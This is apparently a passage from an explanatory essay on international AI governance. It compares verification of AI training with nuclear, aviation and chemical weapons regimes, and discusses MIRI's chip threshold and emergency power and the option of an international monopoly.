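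The main weakness of the nuclear and missile models for AI is that AI training has no visible test. Outsiders could detect a nuclear explosion or a missile flight from abroad, but they can see only the buildings where AI is trained. Scher and colleagues propose adding challenge inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which are more like searching for a secret enrichment plant than counting tests.

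AI is also in everyday use. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* contrasts it with nuclear technology, which governments tightly restricted from the start, and recommends the international rules for aviation as a better guide. Aviation shows how common standards can spread through a huge industry, but airlines want each other's planes to be safe, and no country has to give up building faster ones. Chemicals are the closer comparison for limits on a product that is both common and dangerous. Chemicals with more commercial use have higher thresholds, so most factories file nothing, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips similarly leaves out nearly all households.

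None of the older agreements was designed for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The OPCW's members took 600 days to add the Novichok agents to their lists. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, 600 days is long enough to use up a fivefold margin. MIRI's thirty-day emergency power is meant to prevent such delays, but it lets one official halt an industry for a month, and the change lasts only if both Washington and Beijing agree to keep it.

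Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured at the start of the nuclear age. Under a monopoly, inspectors would need less intrusive access, because any large national project would itself be a violation, but states would give up more of their sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or a regime based on verification is the most feasible for AI.
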